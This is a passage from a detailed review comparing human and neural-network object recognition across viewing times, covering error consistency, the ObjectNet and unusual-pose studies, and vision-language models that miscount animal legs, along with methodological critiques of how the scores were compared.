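Klein and colleagues call averaging the optimal rule, but that depends on the network's probabilities being accurate. Suppose a network is shown a dog and gives 0.80 to the dog classes together and 0.03 to the three elephant classes together. The averages are 0.007 for "dog" and 0.010 for "elephant", so the answer is "elephant". If the probabilities are exactly right, "elephant" is the better guess when dogs and elephants are equally common. But if the network has overestimated a few elephant classes, averaging turns a small error into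 a wrong answer. This should seldom matter on a clear photograph, because a good network gives the elephant classes almost no probability when it is shown a dog.

Distorted pictures are riskier. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) found that networks sometimes became more certain as strong distortions got stronger. In this study, the first of the series with 16 categories, the researchers summed the probabilities of the ImageNet classes in each category. One network mostly answered "dog" or "bird" when a distortion scrambled the alignment of patterns in the picture. Summing may have contributed, since both categories contain many ImageNet classes. It can't be the whole explanation, because the same network answered "bottle" to nearly all pictures with strong noise.

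The group had switched to averaging by 2020, citing a derivation in a later version of the 2018 paper. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) still uses about 83,000 of the group's human trials from 2018. Elsayed and colleagues also summed probabilities in their experiment with altered photographs, as did Jérémie and Perrinet for the animal question. The choice between summing and averaging matters less for that question because roughly four in ten ImageNet classes are animals, so neither answer covers far more classes than the other.

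A simpler rule is to choose the category that contains the network's top class. *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes* (2019) reports that this is less accurate than summing.

Researchers can also retrain the last layer of a network to give answers from the shorter list directly. Geirhos and colleagues decided against this in 2021, when they grouped 227 ImageNet classes into 16 categories. Retraining requires choices about the training pictures and settings, and those choices could bias the comparison. Retraining can also change much of the network. The last layer of ShuffleNet, one of the smaller networks they tested, contains more than half of the network's adjustable values.

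### Mistakes did not match better at short times

People recognised the object about 40% of the time when a picture was shown for 17 ms, compared with 12.5% for guessing. At 267 ms they were right on 94.65% of the clean pictures, 90.76% of the noisy ones and 87.01% of the blurred ones. Blurred pictures were noticeably harder than noisy ones at short presentation times. When Klein and colleagues counted any animal answer to an animal picture as correct, and did the same for vehicles, people reached 90% at around 30 ms.

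Error consistency (κ) did not follow the predicted curve. On the noisy and blurred pictures, κ between people and networks was about 0 at 8.3 ms, when people were guessing, and rose with presentation time to at most about 0.4, with no early peak. From 17 ms onwards, people were more consistent with each other than with the networks. Using only the faster half of the responses, which were about 80 ms quicker on average, did not meaningfully change the results.

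The type of network mattered little either. On the blurred pictures, BagNet was the least like people, as the researchers had expected. AlexNet and EfficientNet also matched people poorly, and the researchers attribute all three results to low accuracy on distorted pictures. That can't be right for EfficientNet, whose accuracy hardly dropped. A better explanation is that it made too few mistakes for κ to be high, as with Noisy Student in 2021.

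### How strongly this counts against the hypothesis

Klein and colleagues found no presentation time at which people's mistakes became more like a network's. If later processing were the main cause of the mismatch, there should have been one. This is good evidence against the simple version of the hypothesis, in which a briefer look is enough to make people and networks err alike.

The rise in κ with presentation time is weaker evidence, because people's accuracy also rose while the networks' stayed the same. The table shows the highest κ a person could have with a network that is right 85% of the time.

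| Person's accuracy | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.21 |
| 70% | 0.58 |
| 85% | 1.00 |

At 17 ms, when people were right about 40% of the time, κ with such a network would have been low even if people and the network processed pictures similarly. Guessing lowers κ further. If people either recognised a picture or guessed at random, 40% correct means they recognised only about 31% of the pictures. A close match in early processing could therefore go unnoticed. κ between people was less limited by this problem, because their accuracies were more alike.

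The middle presentation times give a fairer test. At some point between 17 and 267 ms, people must have been about as accurate as most of the modern networks, so the upper limit on κ would have been high. The less accurate classic networks would have matched people's accuracy at shorter times. Yet all ten networks were still less consistent with people than people were with each other. A stronger analysis would compare each person with a network of equal accuracy at each presentation time.

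Even so, the experiment can't show exactly when the differences arise. The paper's title places them "early in visual processing", but the researchers estimate that people still had up to 200 ms for recurrent processing before answering. They suggest recording brain activity or measuring rapid eye movements to obtain earlier decisions.

The amount of data is another limitation. Each observer completed 384 trials with each type of picture at each of the four middle presentation times, and 192 at the shortest and longest. Both numbers are well short of the 1,000 that three of the paper's authors recommended in 2025. Averaging over many pairs of people and networks makes the overall result steadier, but with only eight or nine people, a few unusual observers could still affect it. The observers' accuracies differed considerably, which the researchers attribute to alertness or motivation.

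The ten networks came from the collection that accompanied the 2021 study. Klein and colleagues are fairly confident that the result extends to other networks trained for accuracy, because the ten were so varied. But they did not test vision-language models that answer questions in words, and those models' errors may overlap with people's to a different degree.

### Clean pictures and faulty labels

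The conclusions apply only to distorted pictures, because people and networks made too few mistakes on clean ones to estimate κ reliably. Klein and colleagues reasonably argue that a difference on distorted pictures is still a sign of different processing, but the size of that difference could be quite different for ordinary photographs.

Clean pictures raise a further problem if networks have seen them before, and all the pictures in the experiment came from ImageNet's training set. To test this, the researchers compared the networks with each other on training and validation images. Without distortion, average κ was 0.19 on the training images and 0.33 on the validation images. For one pair, ResNet-50 and a CLIP network, it was 0 on the training images and 0.67 on the validation images. With noise or blur, the two sets gave nearly the same results, so this problem probably did not affect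 the main comparison. However, κ from one set of clean pictures is weak evidence of how two observers would compare on another.

Some human answers in the 2018 experiments were wrongly counted as mistakes, because at least 9% of the clean pictures that someone misclassified had faulty or ambiguous labels. Such labels can make people look more consistent with each other than they are, because everyone who correctly names the object is marked wrong on the same picture. They can also make people and networks look less alike if the networks have learned to repeat the faulty label.

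The problem pictures had little effect on the earlier results. When Klein and colleagues removed them from the 2021 data, average κ between people on the least distorted pictures fell from 0.43 to 0.40, well within the spread between pairs. Their own clean pictures gave different results from the earlier ones, and they think this is mainly because choosing among 16 categories is much harder than choosing among eight. With eight categories, people made fewer mistakes, which left less evidence of whether they and the networks found the same pictures difficult.

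## Picking from ten names or naming freely

Klein and colleagues kept the same eight options throughout and varied the viewing time. Kul and Wills (2026), in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, also varied the options, and the ranking changed. After a 50 ms view, people who picked from ten names scored 86%, six points lower than a network called CoCa. When people could type any name and CoCa had to choose among ImageNet's 1,000 labels, the two tied on whole photographs, and people led by eight points on photographs cropped to the object. With unlimited viewing time, people led by more than 20 points.

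### Household objects in odd places

The photographs came from ObjectNet, a test set by Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019). ImageNet tends to show objects in typical places and positions, so a network can use the background or the usual angle to recognize them. To remove that help, Barbu and colleagues had 5,982 Mechanical Turk workers photograph things in their own homes. An app told each worker which room to use, how to turn the object (out of 50 possible orientations) and whether to photograph it from above, from the side or at an angle. Workers read a short description of the object but saw no example picture, since an example might have led them to choose a typical object. The 50,000 photographs the researchers kept, out of about 96,000, show 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes.

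On those 113 classes, networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 points lower than they did on ImageNet's own pictures. ResNet-152, for example, got 29% right with its first answer. It recognised 60% to 80% of plungers, safety pins and drills but fewer than 5% of plates.

Some of this drop comes from failing to find the object rather than failing to recognise it. ObjectNet pictures often contain several things, and a network that answers "sofa" for a vase on a sofa is marked wrong. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, drew boxes around the objects in 18,574 of the pictures and gave six networks only what was inside. Accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points, and on bananas it rose from 27% to 70%, but the networks still did much worse than on ImageNet.

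Barbu and colleagues give a preliminary human score of about 95%, based on seven people who listed the objects in each scene. Borji points out that this is a different task from naming one particular object, so the figure is a poor comparison for the networks' scores.

### Six networks and three experiments

Kul and Wills tested three convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet (VGG19, InceptionV3 and ResNet152). They also tested two vision transformers, ViT-B8 and ViT-L16, which divide a picture into patches and relate every patch to all the others. The transformers were trained first on 14 million photographs with 21,000 labels, then on the standard 1,000 labels.

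Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) developed the sixth network, CoCa (Contrastive Captioner), at Google. CoCa trains on pictures paired with text, learning both to turn a picture and its text into similar lists of numbers and to write the text word by word. To classify a picture, it compares the picture's numbers with those for each candidate label, written as a phrase such as "a photo of a plunger", and picks the closest. Changing the options therefore requires only a new list of names. The largest version of CoCa is not public, so Kul and Wills used a smaller open version trained on 13 billion samples from a public collection of captioned images.

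In experiment 1, 25 people saw 600 pictures from ten categories, once for 50 ms and once for 200 ms. A mask followed each picture for 200 ms. The ten names stayed on the screen, and people chose one by pressing a number key, with no deadline. The researchers used ImageNet photographs to retrain the last layer of every network for these categories, except CoCa, which received the category names instead.

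Experiment 2 used 270 pictures of bananas, matches, plungers, TVs, helmets, mugs, plates, vases and baskets. Half appeared whole and half cropped to the object. One group of 25 people saw each picture for 50 ms, and another group looked for as long as they liked. Both groups then saw a mask and typed one word for the object that stood out to them. The networks kept their original outputs, and CoCa received all 1,000 ImageNet labels.

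Experiment 3 returned to a fixed list of answers. It used the same 270 pictures, all whole. The 398 online participants saw each picture for 50 ms and chose among the nine categories. The researchers again retrained every network except CoCa.

| Experiment | Pictures | Viewing time | People's options | CoCa's options | People | CoCa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whole | 50 ms | 10 names | Same categories | 86% | 92% |
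| 1 | Whole | 200 ms | 10 names | Same categories | 92% | 92% |
| 2 | Whole | 50 ms | Any name | 1,000 labels | 71% | 70% |
| 2 | Whole | Unlimited | Any name | 1,000 labels | 94% | 70% |
| 2 | Cropped | 50 ms | Any name | 1,000 labels | 83% | 75% |
| 2 | Cropped | Unlimited | Any name | 1,000 labels | 96% | 75% |
| 3 | Whole | 50 ms | 9 names | Same categories | 86% | 92% |

Kul and Wills report the strength of their evidence as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 4 means that the data are four times as likely if there is a difference as if there is none, and a factor of 0.25 means that they are four times as likely if there is none. CoCa's six-point lead in experiment 1 has a factor of only 3, which is weak evidence. The same lead in experiment 3 has a factor above 1,000, because the human average comes from 398 people instead of 25. The tie on whole pictures in experiment 2 has a factor of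 0.25, which is moderate evidence of no real difference.

ViT-B8 also beat people in experiment 3, scoring about 90%. ViT-L16 matched them at about 87%, and the three convolutional networks scored lower.

### Why the ranking changed

CoCa's score fell from 92% to 70% when the list grew from nine categories to 1,000 labels. Kul and Wills expected networks to do worse in experiment 2 because they would lose the benefit of retraining, but that can't explain CoCa's drop, since CoCa was never retrained. The mix of pictures may have contributed a little, because only half of those in experiment 2 were shown whole.

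A drop of this size is not surprising. In Hacker and Ratcliff's model, an observer who gets 92% with nine equally tempting options would get about 44% with 1,000. CoCa did much better than that, presumably because most of the extra labels name things that are nothing like a mug. A few are easy to confuse with one, though. For example, ImageNet has both "coffee mug" and "cup".

The other five networks lost their retrained last layer and also had a longer list of possible answers, so the experiments can't show how much each change mattered. A third condition would separate the two by keeping the original outputs but allowing only the nine relevant categories as answers, much as Klein and colleagues did with eight.

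People's scores fell too, from 86% to 71% on whole pictures at 50 ms. Kul and Wills take the smaller drop as a sign that human vision is more robust and flexible. But people's drop was seven points smaller than CoCa's, and the human scores came from a small laboratory group and a large online one. More importantly, typing any name is not the human equivalent of choosing from 1,000 labels. People know far more than 1,000 names, but they don't consider them all equally. In experiment 2 they saw 270 pictures from only nine categories, so after a few minutes they could probably guess that the next blurred shape would be another mug, plate or helmet. CoCa judged each picture without using the earlier ones. When people misnamed helmets, they often called them balls, mugs, bowls or plates. All four are round, but mugs and plates were also among the nine categories.

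The task was also harder for people because they had to name whatever stood out. A person who clearly saw both the vase and the sofa could lose a point by typing "sofa". A list of nine names prevents this, because "sofa" is not on it. With the list, people know which objects to look for as well as what to call them.

Cropping the picture removes most of this problem. It raised people's score by 12 points at 50 ms, but by only two when they had unlimited time. Kul and Wills conclude that a full background hurts networks more than people. But cropping raised CoCa's score by only five points, less than it raised people's at 50 ms. People may have gained more because they could not move their eyes to the object in that time. About 44% of the uncropped pictures also showed the object somewhere unusual, such as a plate on a bed, which may mislead a person who has seen little more than the general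 scene.

Viewing time made the largest difference. On whole pictures, people's free-naming score rose from 71% to 94% when they could look as long as they liked. Switching from ten names to free naming had only removed CoCa's lead, so people's 24-point lead over CoCa comes almost entirely from the longer look. On cropped pictures, however, people were already ahead after 50 ms.

Kul and Wills could have given CoCa a task closer to the human one. They say that they could not ask the networks for free names because the networks' designs allow only 1,000 fixed outputs. This is true of the other five, but Yu and colleagues built CoCa to write captions as well as match labels. Kul and Wills could have asked it to name each picture freely and marked its answers by the same rules as people's. Kisel and colleagues test open naming in newer vision-language models in much this way.

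### How the pictures and the marking affected the scores

For experiment 1, Kul and Wills ranked the 113 shared classes by how well convolutional networks recognised them. They chose three classes from the bottom (plates, vases and baskets), four from the middle and three from the top, without using human scores. This is a reasonable way to get a range of difficulty for networks, but it makes some results likely in advance. People were far ahead of the convolutional networks on plates, vases and baskets, and would probably have been ahead on any three classes chosen because those networks fail on them. Selecting classes that people find hard might have included more helmets and fewer plates.

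The overall averages depend on the same choice of classes. A test with six easy classes and three hard ones would have raised the convolutional networks' scores without any change in the networks. The problem is smaller for CoCa, whose mistakes did not determine the ranking. In experiment 1 it beat people on baskets, one of the three hard classes. Kul and Wills conclude that the newest networks still do much worse than people on the hardest categories. Experiment 2 mostly supports this, but in experiment 3 CoCa roughly matched or beat people on those categories.

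For experiments 2 and 3, Kul and Wills also first asked eight volunteers to name the pictures, and kept only those to which all eight gave the same name. They did this because some of ObjectNet's labels are wrong, as some of ImageNet's are, and because Borji found objects that people can recognise only after careful study.

This filter is strict. If volunteers answer independently and each has the same chance of giving the expected name, a picture that 95% of people would name correctly has a 66% chance of passing, and one that 80% would name correctly has a 17% chance. The remaining pictures are easy for people to name, so the scores of 94% and 96% with unlimited time partly reflect how the researchers chose the pictures. No similar filter removed pictures that networks find hard.

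The filter helps networks in one way, by removing pictures with wrong labels or no recognisable object, but on balance it should still favour people. This makes people's lead in experiment 2 less impressive and CoCa's lead in experiment 3 more convincing, since the pictures were selected for human agreement.

Free naming also requires someone to decide which answers are right. An appendix to *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* gives the rules used there. The researchers corrected spelling, so "plnger" counted as "plunger", and they accepted "matchstick" for "match" and "television" for "TV". They also shortened longer answers that contained the expected name, so "vase on the sofa" became "vase", although the instructions asked for a single word.

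Most of these corrections are sensible, since typing errors don't reflect how well someone recognized a picture. But a person who typed two objects got credit if either was right, while a network was scored only on its top label. The researchers developed the rules by reading one participant's answers at a time and adding corrections for new problems. How they treated near-synonyms could matter a good deal. If they accepted "cup" for a mug only from people, people would gain points for an answer that earned a network none. The published examples don't show whether they did this.

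### Does retraining make the test fairer?

A person who sees ten names on the screen can ignore every other word they know. A network with 1,000 outputs can't do this unless researchers modify it. On this view, retraining the last layer removes an unfair disadvantage. Kul and Wills retrained it in experiment 1 for this reason, and Jérémie and Perrinet did the same when they gave VGG16 a new output for animals. The network still uses the visual features it already had.

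The opposing view is that retraining gives the network practice that people don't get. The people in experiment 1 had no training phase, and Kul and Wills assumed they already knew what a mug was. Each retrained network went through roughly a thousand labelled photographs per category 25 times. Kul and Wills thought this had favoured the networks, so they did not retrain them for experiment 2. In a 2025 doctoral thesis on the same experiments, Kul writes that this advantage "may overestimate machine capabilities relative to humans".

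The size of the advantage depends on the pictures used for retraining. Kul and Wills used ImageNet's training photographs, which all five retrained networks had already seen, so the networks gained no new views of mugs or plates. They learned to separate a few categories from one another without regard to the other labels, which is close to what people do when they read a list of options.

Retraining on ObjectNet itself would give the network a much bigger advantage, because it would show the network the unusual angles and settings that make the test hard. ObjectNet's terms forbid it for this reason. Barbu and colleagues made one exception to measure the effect. Retraining the last layer of ResNet-152 on eight ObjectNet pictures per class raised its score on the shared classes from 29% to 39%. Sixteen pictures per class raised it to 45%, and 64 pictures raised it to 50%.

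Neither side of the dispute can dismiss CoCa's result. It had the highest scores in experiments 1 and 3 without retraining, and giving it the category names is about as close as a researcher can get to showing people the same names. CoCa had been trained on billions of captioned pictures, but people also come to the test with years of experience of mugs and plates, and no change to the last layer can make those histories equal.

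For the other networks, a high score after retraining does not show that they would name the objects correctly without being limited to a short list. The retrained ViT-B8's score of 90%, for example, shows only that its features are good enough to tell nine household objects apart. Kul and Wills recommend short lists and retraining for finding out what a network can do at its best, and the unchanged 1,000 labels as a stricter test of how well it generalises. They also suggest giving people the full list of 1,000 labels, which would make the stricter test more even.

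### What the human average hides

CoCa's 92% is above the human average of 86% in experiment 3, but the 398 people's scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 13.5 points. CoCa was therefore less than half a standard deviation above the average. If the scores followed a bell curve, about a third of the people would have beaten it. The true share is probably higher. Scores can't exceed 100%, which is only about one standard deviation above the average, so a spread this wide suggests that a minority of very low scores pulled the average down.

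Some of those low scores may come from tiredness or distraction, which lower the human average just as much as failing to see the object does. People took the test on their own computers, and the researchers could only ask them to find a quiet room. After a five-minute break, everyone saw the same 270 pictures again. The average hardly changed, at 85%, but the standard deviation rose to 18.6 points. Most people gave largely the same answers both times, but for 111 of the 398, the match between the two sets of answers fell below what the researchers count as substantial agreement.

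The very large Bayes factor for CoCa's lead needs the same care. It shows that people like these would almost certainly average below 92% on these 270 pictures, but it doesn't account for the uncertainty from the choice of pictures. If the pictures were a random sample, CoCa's 92% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, and using only nine categories adds more uncertainty.

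Kul and Wills also looked for individual strengths and weaknesses by comparing each person's scores on all 36 pairs of categories. They counted two categories as different only if the scores were more than 30 points apart. This gave 103 distinct patterns. The most common, shared by 65% of people, was no differences. Most of the variation in the other patterns involved helmets. The group average for helmets was 74%, but that probably describes few individuals well, because many people recognised helmets about as well as everything else and others did much worse.

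CoCa was the only network with no differences between categories, which Kul and Wills describe as a match with the most common human pattern. This shows that CoCa had no glaring weakness, unlike ViT-B8, whose overall score was only two points lower. But the 30-point threshold is generous, so a person who recognised all the bananas and 70% of the helmets would have the same pattern as someone who recognised 95% of both. Any observer that is good at all nine categories will match this pattern, whatever mistakes it makes.

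High accuracy also explains most of the agreement between people and networks on single pictures. Kul and Wills measured how often two observers gave the same answer, using a version of κ that corrects for chance but, unlike error consistency, not for accuracy. In experiment 3, CoCa and the two transformers had values of 0.77 to 0.82 with people, and CoCa agreed with people more than people agreed with one another. But if mistakes were unrelated, an observer who is right 92% of the time and one who is right 86% of the time would still have a κ of about 0.77, while two people who are each right 86% of the time would have only 0.71. Kul and Wills caution that higher accuracy can raise agreement. They also found that when people and networks were both wrong about a picture, they often gave different wrong answers, especially for whole pictures in experiment 2. The free-naming task makes this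 more likely, because people could type words that were not among the networks' 1,000 labels.

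## Pictures that need more than a glimpse

When Kul and Wills let people look for as long as they liked, free naming improved by 23 points on whole photographs but by only 13 on cropped ones. A short view lowers people's performance more on some pictures than on others, so a presentation time that is fair for one set may be much too short for another.

Cadieu and colleagues showed monkeys each picture for 100 ms while recording from electrodes in their visual cortex. They chose 100 ms because it fits within a single fixation, let them collect nearly twice as much data as 200 ms would have, and is long enough for people to do well. To check the last point, they ran an online test in which people saw the study's computer-generated pictures for between 25 ms and 2 seconds, then clicked on one of seven categories, such as cars, fruits or animals. Accuracy at 100 ms was 92% of accuracy at 2 seconds.

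People scored 85% at 100 ms, which implies about 92% at 2 seconds. The networks in the study scored 77%, so the longer time would have increased the human lead from eight points to about 15. That is a fairly small change, but the pictures showed ordinary objects and people had only seven options.

### Minimum viewing time

Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, measured how long people need to see each picture to recognize what it shows. They used pictures of 50 kinds of household object found in both ImageNet and ObjectNet, cropped to the object. Online participants saw a picture for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 ms or for 10 seconds, followed by a mask. They then chose among the 50 names with no time limit. Seven people saw each picture at each of the six durations, and nobody saw the same picture twice. After dropping faulty pictures, the researchers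 had about 200,000 answers for 4,771 pictures.

A picture's minimum viewing time is the shortest time, out of six, at which most of the seven people named it correctly. With so few people, this is a rough measure for any one picture. If 70% of all people would recognise a picture at 100 ms, a group of seven would fail to reach a majority about one time in eight. The shortest of the six times, 17 ms, is also unreliable online, because some monitors show the picture for about twice as long. In a laboratory check with a fast monitor, accuracy at 17 ms was half the online figure.

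Minimum viewing time also depends on the label set. Mayo and colleagues picked 50 classes that look different from one another, so a person who glimpsed something long and thin with a handle could rule out most of the list. The same picture would probably need a longer view if the list included several similar tools.

The researchers measured each picture's difficulty by counting the wrong answers among the 42 it received. Most pictures had few. The distribution of wrong answers was nearly the same for ImageNet and ObjectNet, although ObjectNet is much harder for networks. ResNet-50, for example, scored 87% on the ImageNet pictures and 60% on the ObjectNet ones. Cropping may have made the two sets more alike for people by removing clutter from ObjectNet's photographs.

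Network accuracy fell as minimum viewing time rose. The table shows this for ResNet-50 and one of the largest public versions of CLIP. Each row covers a separate group of pictures.

| Minimum viewing time | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, ObjectNet | CLIP, ImageNet | CLIP, ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 ms | 94% | 80% | 98% | 97% |
| 50 ms | 96% | 80% | 97% | 94% |
| 100 ms | 85% | 63% | 93% | 89% |
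| 150 ms | 85% | 53% | 91% | 81% |
| 250 ms | 80% | 45% | 86% | 78% |
| 10 seconds | 65% | 27% | 72% | 70% |

ObjectNet is the cleaner test because the researchers had trained ResNet-50 further on ImageNet pictures of the same 50 classes. CLIP had no such training, and its accuracy fell much less on the difficult ObjectNet pictures.

Larger networks did not always narrow this gap. Going from ResNet-18 to the much deeper ResNet-152 cut the difference between ImageNet and ObjectNet scores from 18 to 8 points on the pictures that need the least viewing time, but raised it from 28 to 42 points on those that need the most. A larger version of CLIP cut the difference on the slowest pictures from 15 points to 2.

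### What a mostly easy benchmark hides

People in the laboratory were right on nearly all pictures after 10 seconds, including the hardest. The pictures in the bottom row of the table therefore produce opposite results at different presentation times. By definition, most people failed to recognise them at 250 ms, so CLIP's 70% or more would beat people at that speed. After 10 seconds, people would win easily. (The comparison at 250 ms is somewhat unfair to people, since their own failures put the pictures in that group.)

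A benchmark with few such pictures will barely show the difference between people and networks. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 gets 95.5% of the pictures that people need 50 ms to recognize and 64.7% of those that take them 10 seconds. Suppose a person with plenty of time gets 98% of all pictures right. If nine in ten pictures come from the 50 ms group, the network averages 92% and the person leads by six points. With equal numbers from each group, the same network averages 80% and the same person leads by 18 points.

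Mayo and colleagues estimate that slightly under 90% of performance on current benchmarks comes from pictures that are easy for people. They suspect that the way researchers build datasets contributes to this. If several workers have to agree quickly on a label, the pictures that researchers keep will tend to be ones people recognise at once.

### Objects in unusual poses

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) varied the difficulty of a picture while keeping the object the same. They rendered 51 objects, such as a guitar and an airliner, against a plain background, both upright and in unusual rotations. Twelve people saw each picture for 40 ms and another twelve for 150 ms. After each picture, they saw a mask of flickering coloured squares and then chose between two names. All 24 later saw their pictures again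 without a time limit. The networks chose between the same two names.

| | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, no limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

People reached 92% of their untimed score on upright objects after a 40 ms view, the same share that Cadieu and colleagues found at 100 ms. On rotated objects, they reached only 89% even after 150 ms. An experimenter who used upright objects to choose a presentation time would put people at a disadvantage on rotated ones.

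The researchers used EfficientNet to choose the poses, which lowered the networks' average. EfficientNet had failed on 45 of the 96 rotated pictures. The other five networks scored 54% on those and 80% on the rest, while people did about equally well on both. According to the paper, EfficientNet fails on only about 14.5% of random poses. Weighting the two groups to match that rate gives the five networks roughly 76%, which would put them ahead of people at 40 ms and behind them at 150 ms.

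The untimed condition differed from the timed ones in more than viewing time. There was no mask, people had seen the pictures before, and the two names were on the screen with the picture instead of appearing after it had gone. Someone unsure whether a shape was a stretcher or a matchstick could check each name against it. Ollikka and colleagues think the earlier glimpse made little difference because the untimed task was so easy, but comparing the names with the picture may have helped.

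Gemini 1.5 Flash came within about a point of people with unlimited time, so the general claim that AI fails on unusual poses was already out of date in 2024. It answered in one or two words, without writing out any reasoning first. People may need extra time for these pictures even if a network doesn't. The researchers caution that Gemini may have seen the 3D objects in training, since they were available online.

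### Matching views and counting legs

In *Evaluating multiview object consistency in humans and image models* (Bonnen, Fu and colleagues, 2024), people saw sets of pictures taken from different viewpoints and had to find the one that showed a different object, without having to name any objects. Some objects were familiar, such as chairs, and others were abstract computer-generated shapes. More than 500 people completed about 35,000 trials. They outperformed all the vision models in the study by a wide margin, including CLIP and DINOv2, a network that learns from pictures without labels. People took longer on difficult trials, but they chose how long to take, so this does not show how much accuracy they would have lost with less time.

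Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, varied the viewing time. They used an image generator to add a leg to 91 animals, producing three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. Seventy-eight people each saw five normal and five altered animals and said how many legs each had. Their average accuracy rose from 72% at 0.2 seconds to 97% at 2 seconds, but many of the correct answers at short times were for normal animals.

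| | Normal animals | Altered animals |
|---|---|---|
| People, 0.2 seconds | 93% | 50% |
| People, 0.5 seconds | 99% | 70% |
| People, 1 second | 98% | 83% |
| People, 2 seconds | 100% | 94% |
| Five vision-language models, average | 100% | 2% |

When they saw the pictures for 0.2 seconds, people gave the usual number of legs for about a third of the altered animals. The models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, did so 94% of the time. The size of the human lead depended on how long people saw the pictures, but they were far ahead even at the shortest time.

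People and models took slightly different tests. People picked a number from a list, while the models had to supply one. People also answered ten questions in a row, so they could learn from the first strange animal to expect more, whereas the models saw each picture on its own. When Vo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 two labelled examples and a hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs, its accuracy rose from 10% to 61%. The same help raised o4-mini's accuracy only from 0.2% to 8%, so not expecting strange animals explains some models' failures much better than others'.

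A longer look would probably not have helped the models, at least judging by a small one called LLaVA-OneVision. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the part that processes the image, and it told four-legged from five-legged mammals 95% of the time. Yet the complete model answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged ones. The image output contained the information about the extra leg, but what the model had learned about animals seems to have overridden it.

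The newest general models in the study, GPT-5 and Grok-4, scored 5% and 3% on the altered animals. Moondream, a much smaller model trained to count by pointing at each item, scored 74%, so some networks could already do much better in 2025. Companies have since released far more capable models than GPT-5 and Grok-4, so those two scores and the 2024 results on matching views are weak evidence of how models perform in late 2026.

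### What people do with the extra time

Recurrent processing may explain why more time helps. Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019, *Nature Neuroscience*) tested this by finding hundreds of pictures that people and monkeys recognised but a feedforward network did not, and matching them with pictures that the network could also recognise. They recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, where cells respond to particular kinds of object. Activity there took about 30 ms longer to reveal the object in the pictures that the network had failed to recognise.

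This delay fits the idea that signals had to circulate before the brain could recognise the picture. Feedforward networks also predicted the later activity poorly, though much deeper ones did better, as did shallower networks with internal loops. Extra layers may therefore serve some of the same function as recurrence, which would help to explain how a network without loops could recognise a difficult picture.

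The pictures in that experiment appeared for only 100 ms. If recurrence was already active by then, a longer view must add something else. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people may need time to accumulate evidence. Fine detail reaches the higher visual areas later than coarse shape, and a longer view lets the brain average out noise. Recurrent circuits could carry out this averaging, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

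Eye movements could also explain some of the improvement on unusual poses, but not all of it. People gained 29 points between 40 ms and unlimited time, and 19 of those came by 150 ms, before the eyes could usually have moved to another part of the picture. The other ten could come from eye movements, deliberate reasoning about what the object might be, or having the names on the screen.

Eye movements probably matter much more for counting legs. A person who moves their eyes every 200 to 250 ms can look at eight to ten points in 2 seconds, enough to inspect each leg in turn. With only 0.2 seconds, they have to judge the number from a single fixation. The improvement with longer viewing is therefore poor evidence for recurrence within the visual system.

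An experimenter can also limit eye movements directly. In *Predicting Reaction Time to Comprehend Scenes with Foveated Scene Understanding Maps* (2025), each of 277 scenes disappeared after an eye tracker detected two or four eye movements, and the viewer then described the scene. But each additional movement also gives the viewer more time to see the picture. To separate the effects of eye movements and viewing time, researchers could show a picture for the same time to people who keep their eyes still and to people who move them freely.

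### What could stand for time in a network

The most literal counterpart of viewing time is a network's running time. Cadieu and colleagues report that one network took 8.4 seconds per batch of 128 images, so its average of 65 ms per image is not directly comparable to a brief human view. A faster chip would also shorten the running time without changing the network's answers, whereas people make more mistakes when they have less time.

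The number of processing steps is a better candidate. For it to be more than an analogy, pictures that take people longer should also need more steps from a network, and those steps should make the network more accurate on them. Mayo and colleagues found some support for the first condition. They attached a simple classifier after each block of layers in ResNet-50 and noted where the predictions stopped changing. On pictures that take people longer, the predictions settled in later layers. The relationship is loose, though. Even when they combined this measure with how late in training the network learned a picture and how small a change would fool it, they could sort pictures into short, medium and long viewing times with only 48% accuracy.

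Their results for MSDNet bear on the second condition. This network has five exits at increasing depth, so it can give an answer early or continue processing. These are its scores on ObjectNet:

| Exit | Pictures people recognise at 17 ms | Pictures that take people 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11% |
| 2 | 62% | 16% |
| 3 | 71% | 22% |
| 4 | 77% | 22% |
| 5 | 74% | 22% |

More processing helped the network most on pictures that people recognise at once. On pictures that people need longer to recognise, the network stopped improving at the third exit, with accuracy far below what people reach given time. Early exits therefore reproduce the general rise in accuracy with time, but not people's continued improvement on the pictures that take them longer.

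Internal loops did not solve the problem either. CORnet-S, the network with loops modelled on the brain, scored 20% on the slow ObjectNet pictures, about the same as ResNet-18, which has no loops. Running such a network for more steps might help, but Mayo and colleagues doubt that a step can simply be treated as a unit of viewing time.

Many vision-language models can also write out reasoning before they answer, and researchers can count the tokens, or pieces of text, that they use. On a subset of their questions, Vo and colleagues found that accuracy rose to about 40% as the number of tokens increased, then fell. The token count resembles human response time more than presentation time, because the model controls how much it writes. o3 wrote no reasoning for 36% of questions. A long answer may mean that the question was hard for the model, just as slow responses in Mayo and colleagues' experiment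 tended to be less accurate. To find out what the reasoning contributes, researchers would have to assign token limits at random, as they do with presentation times.

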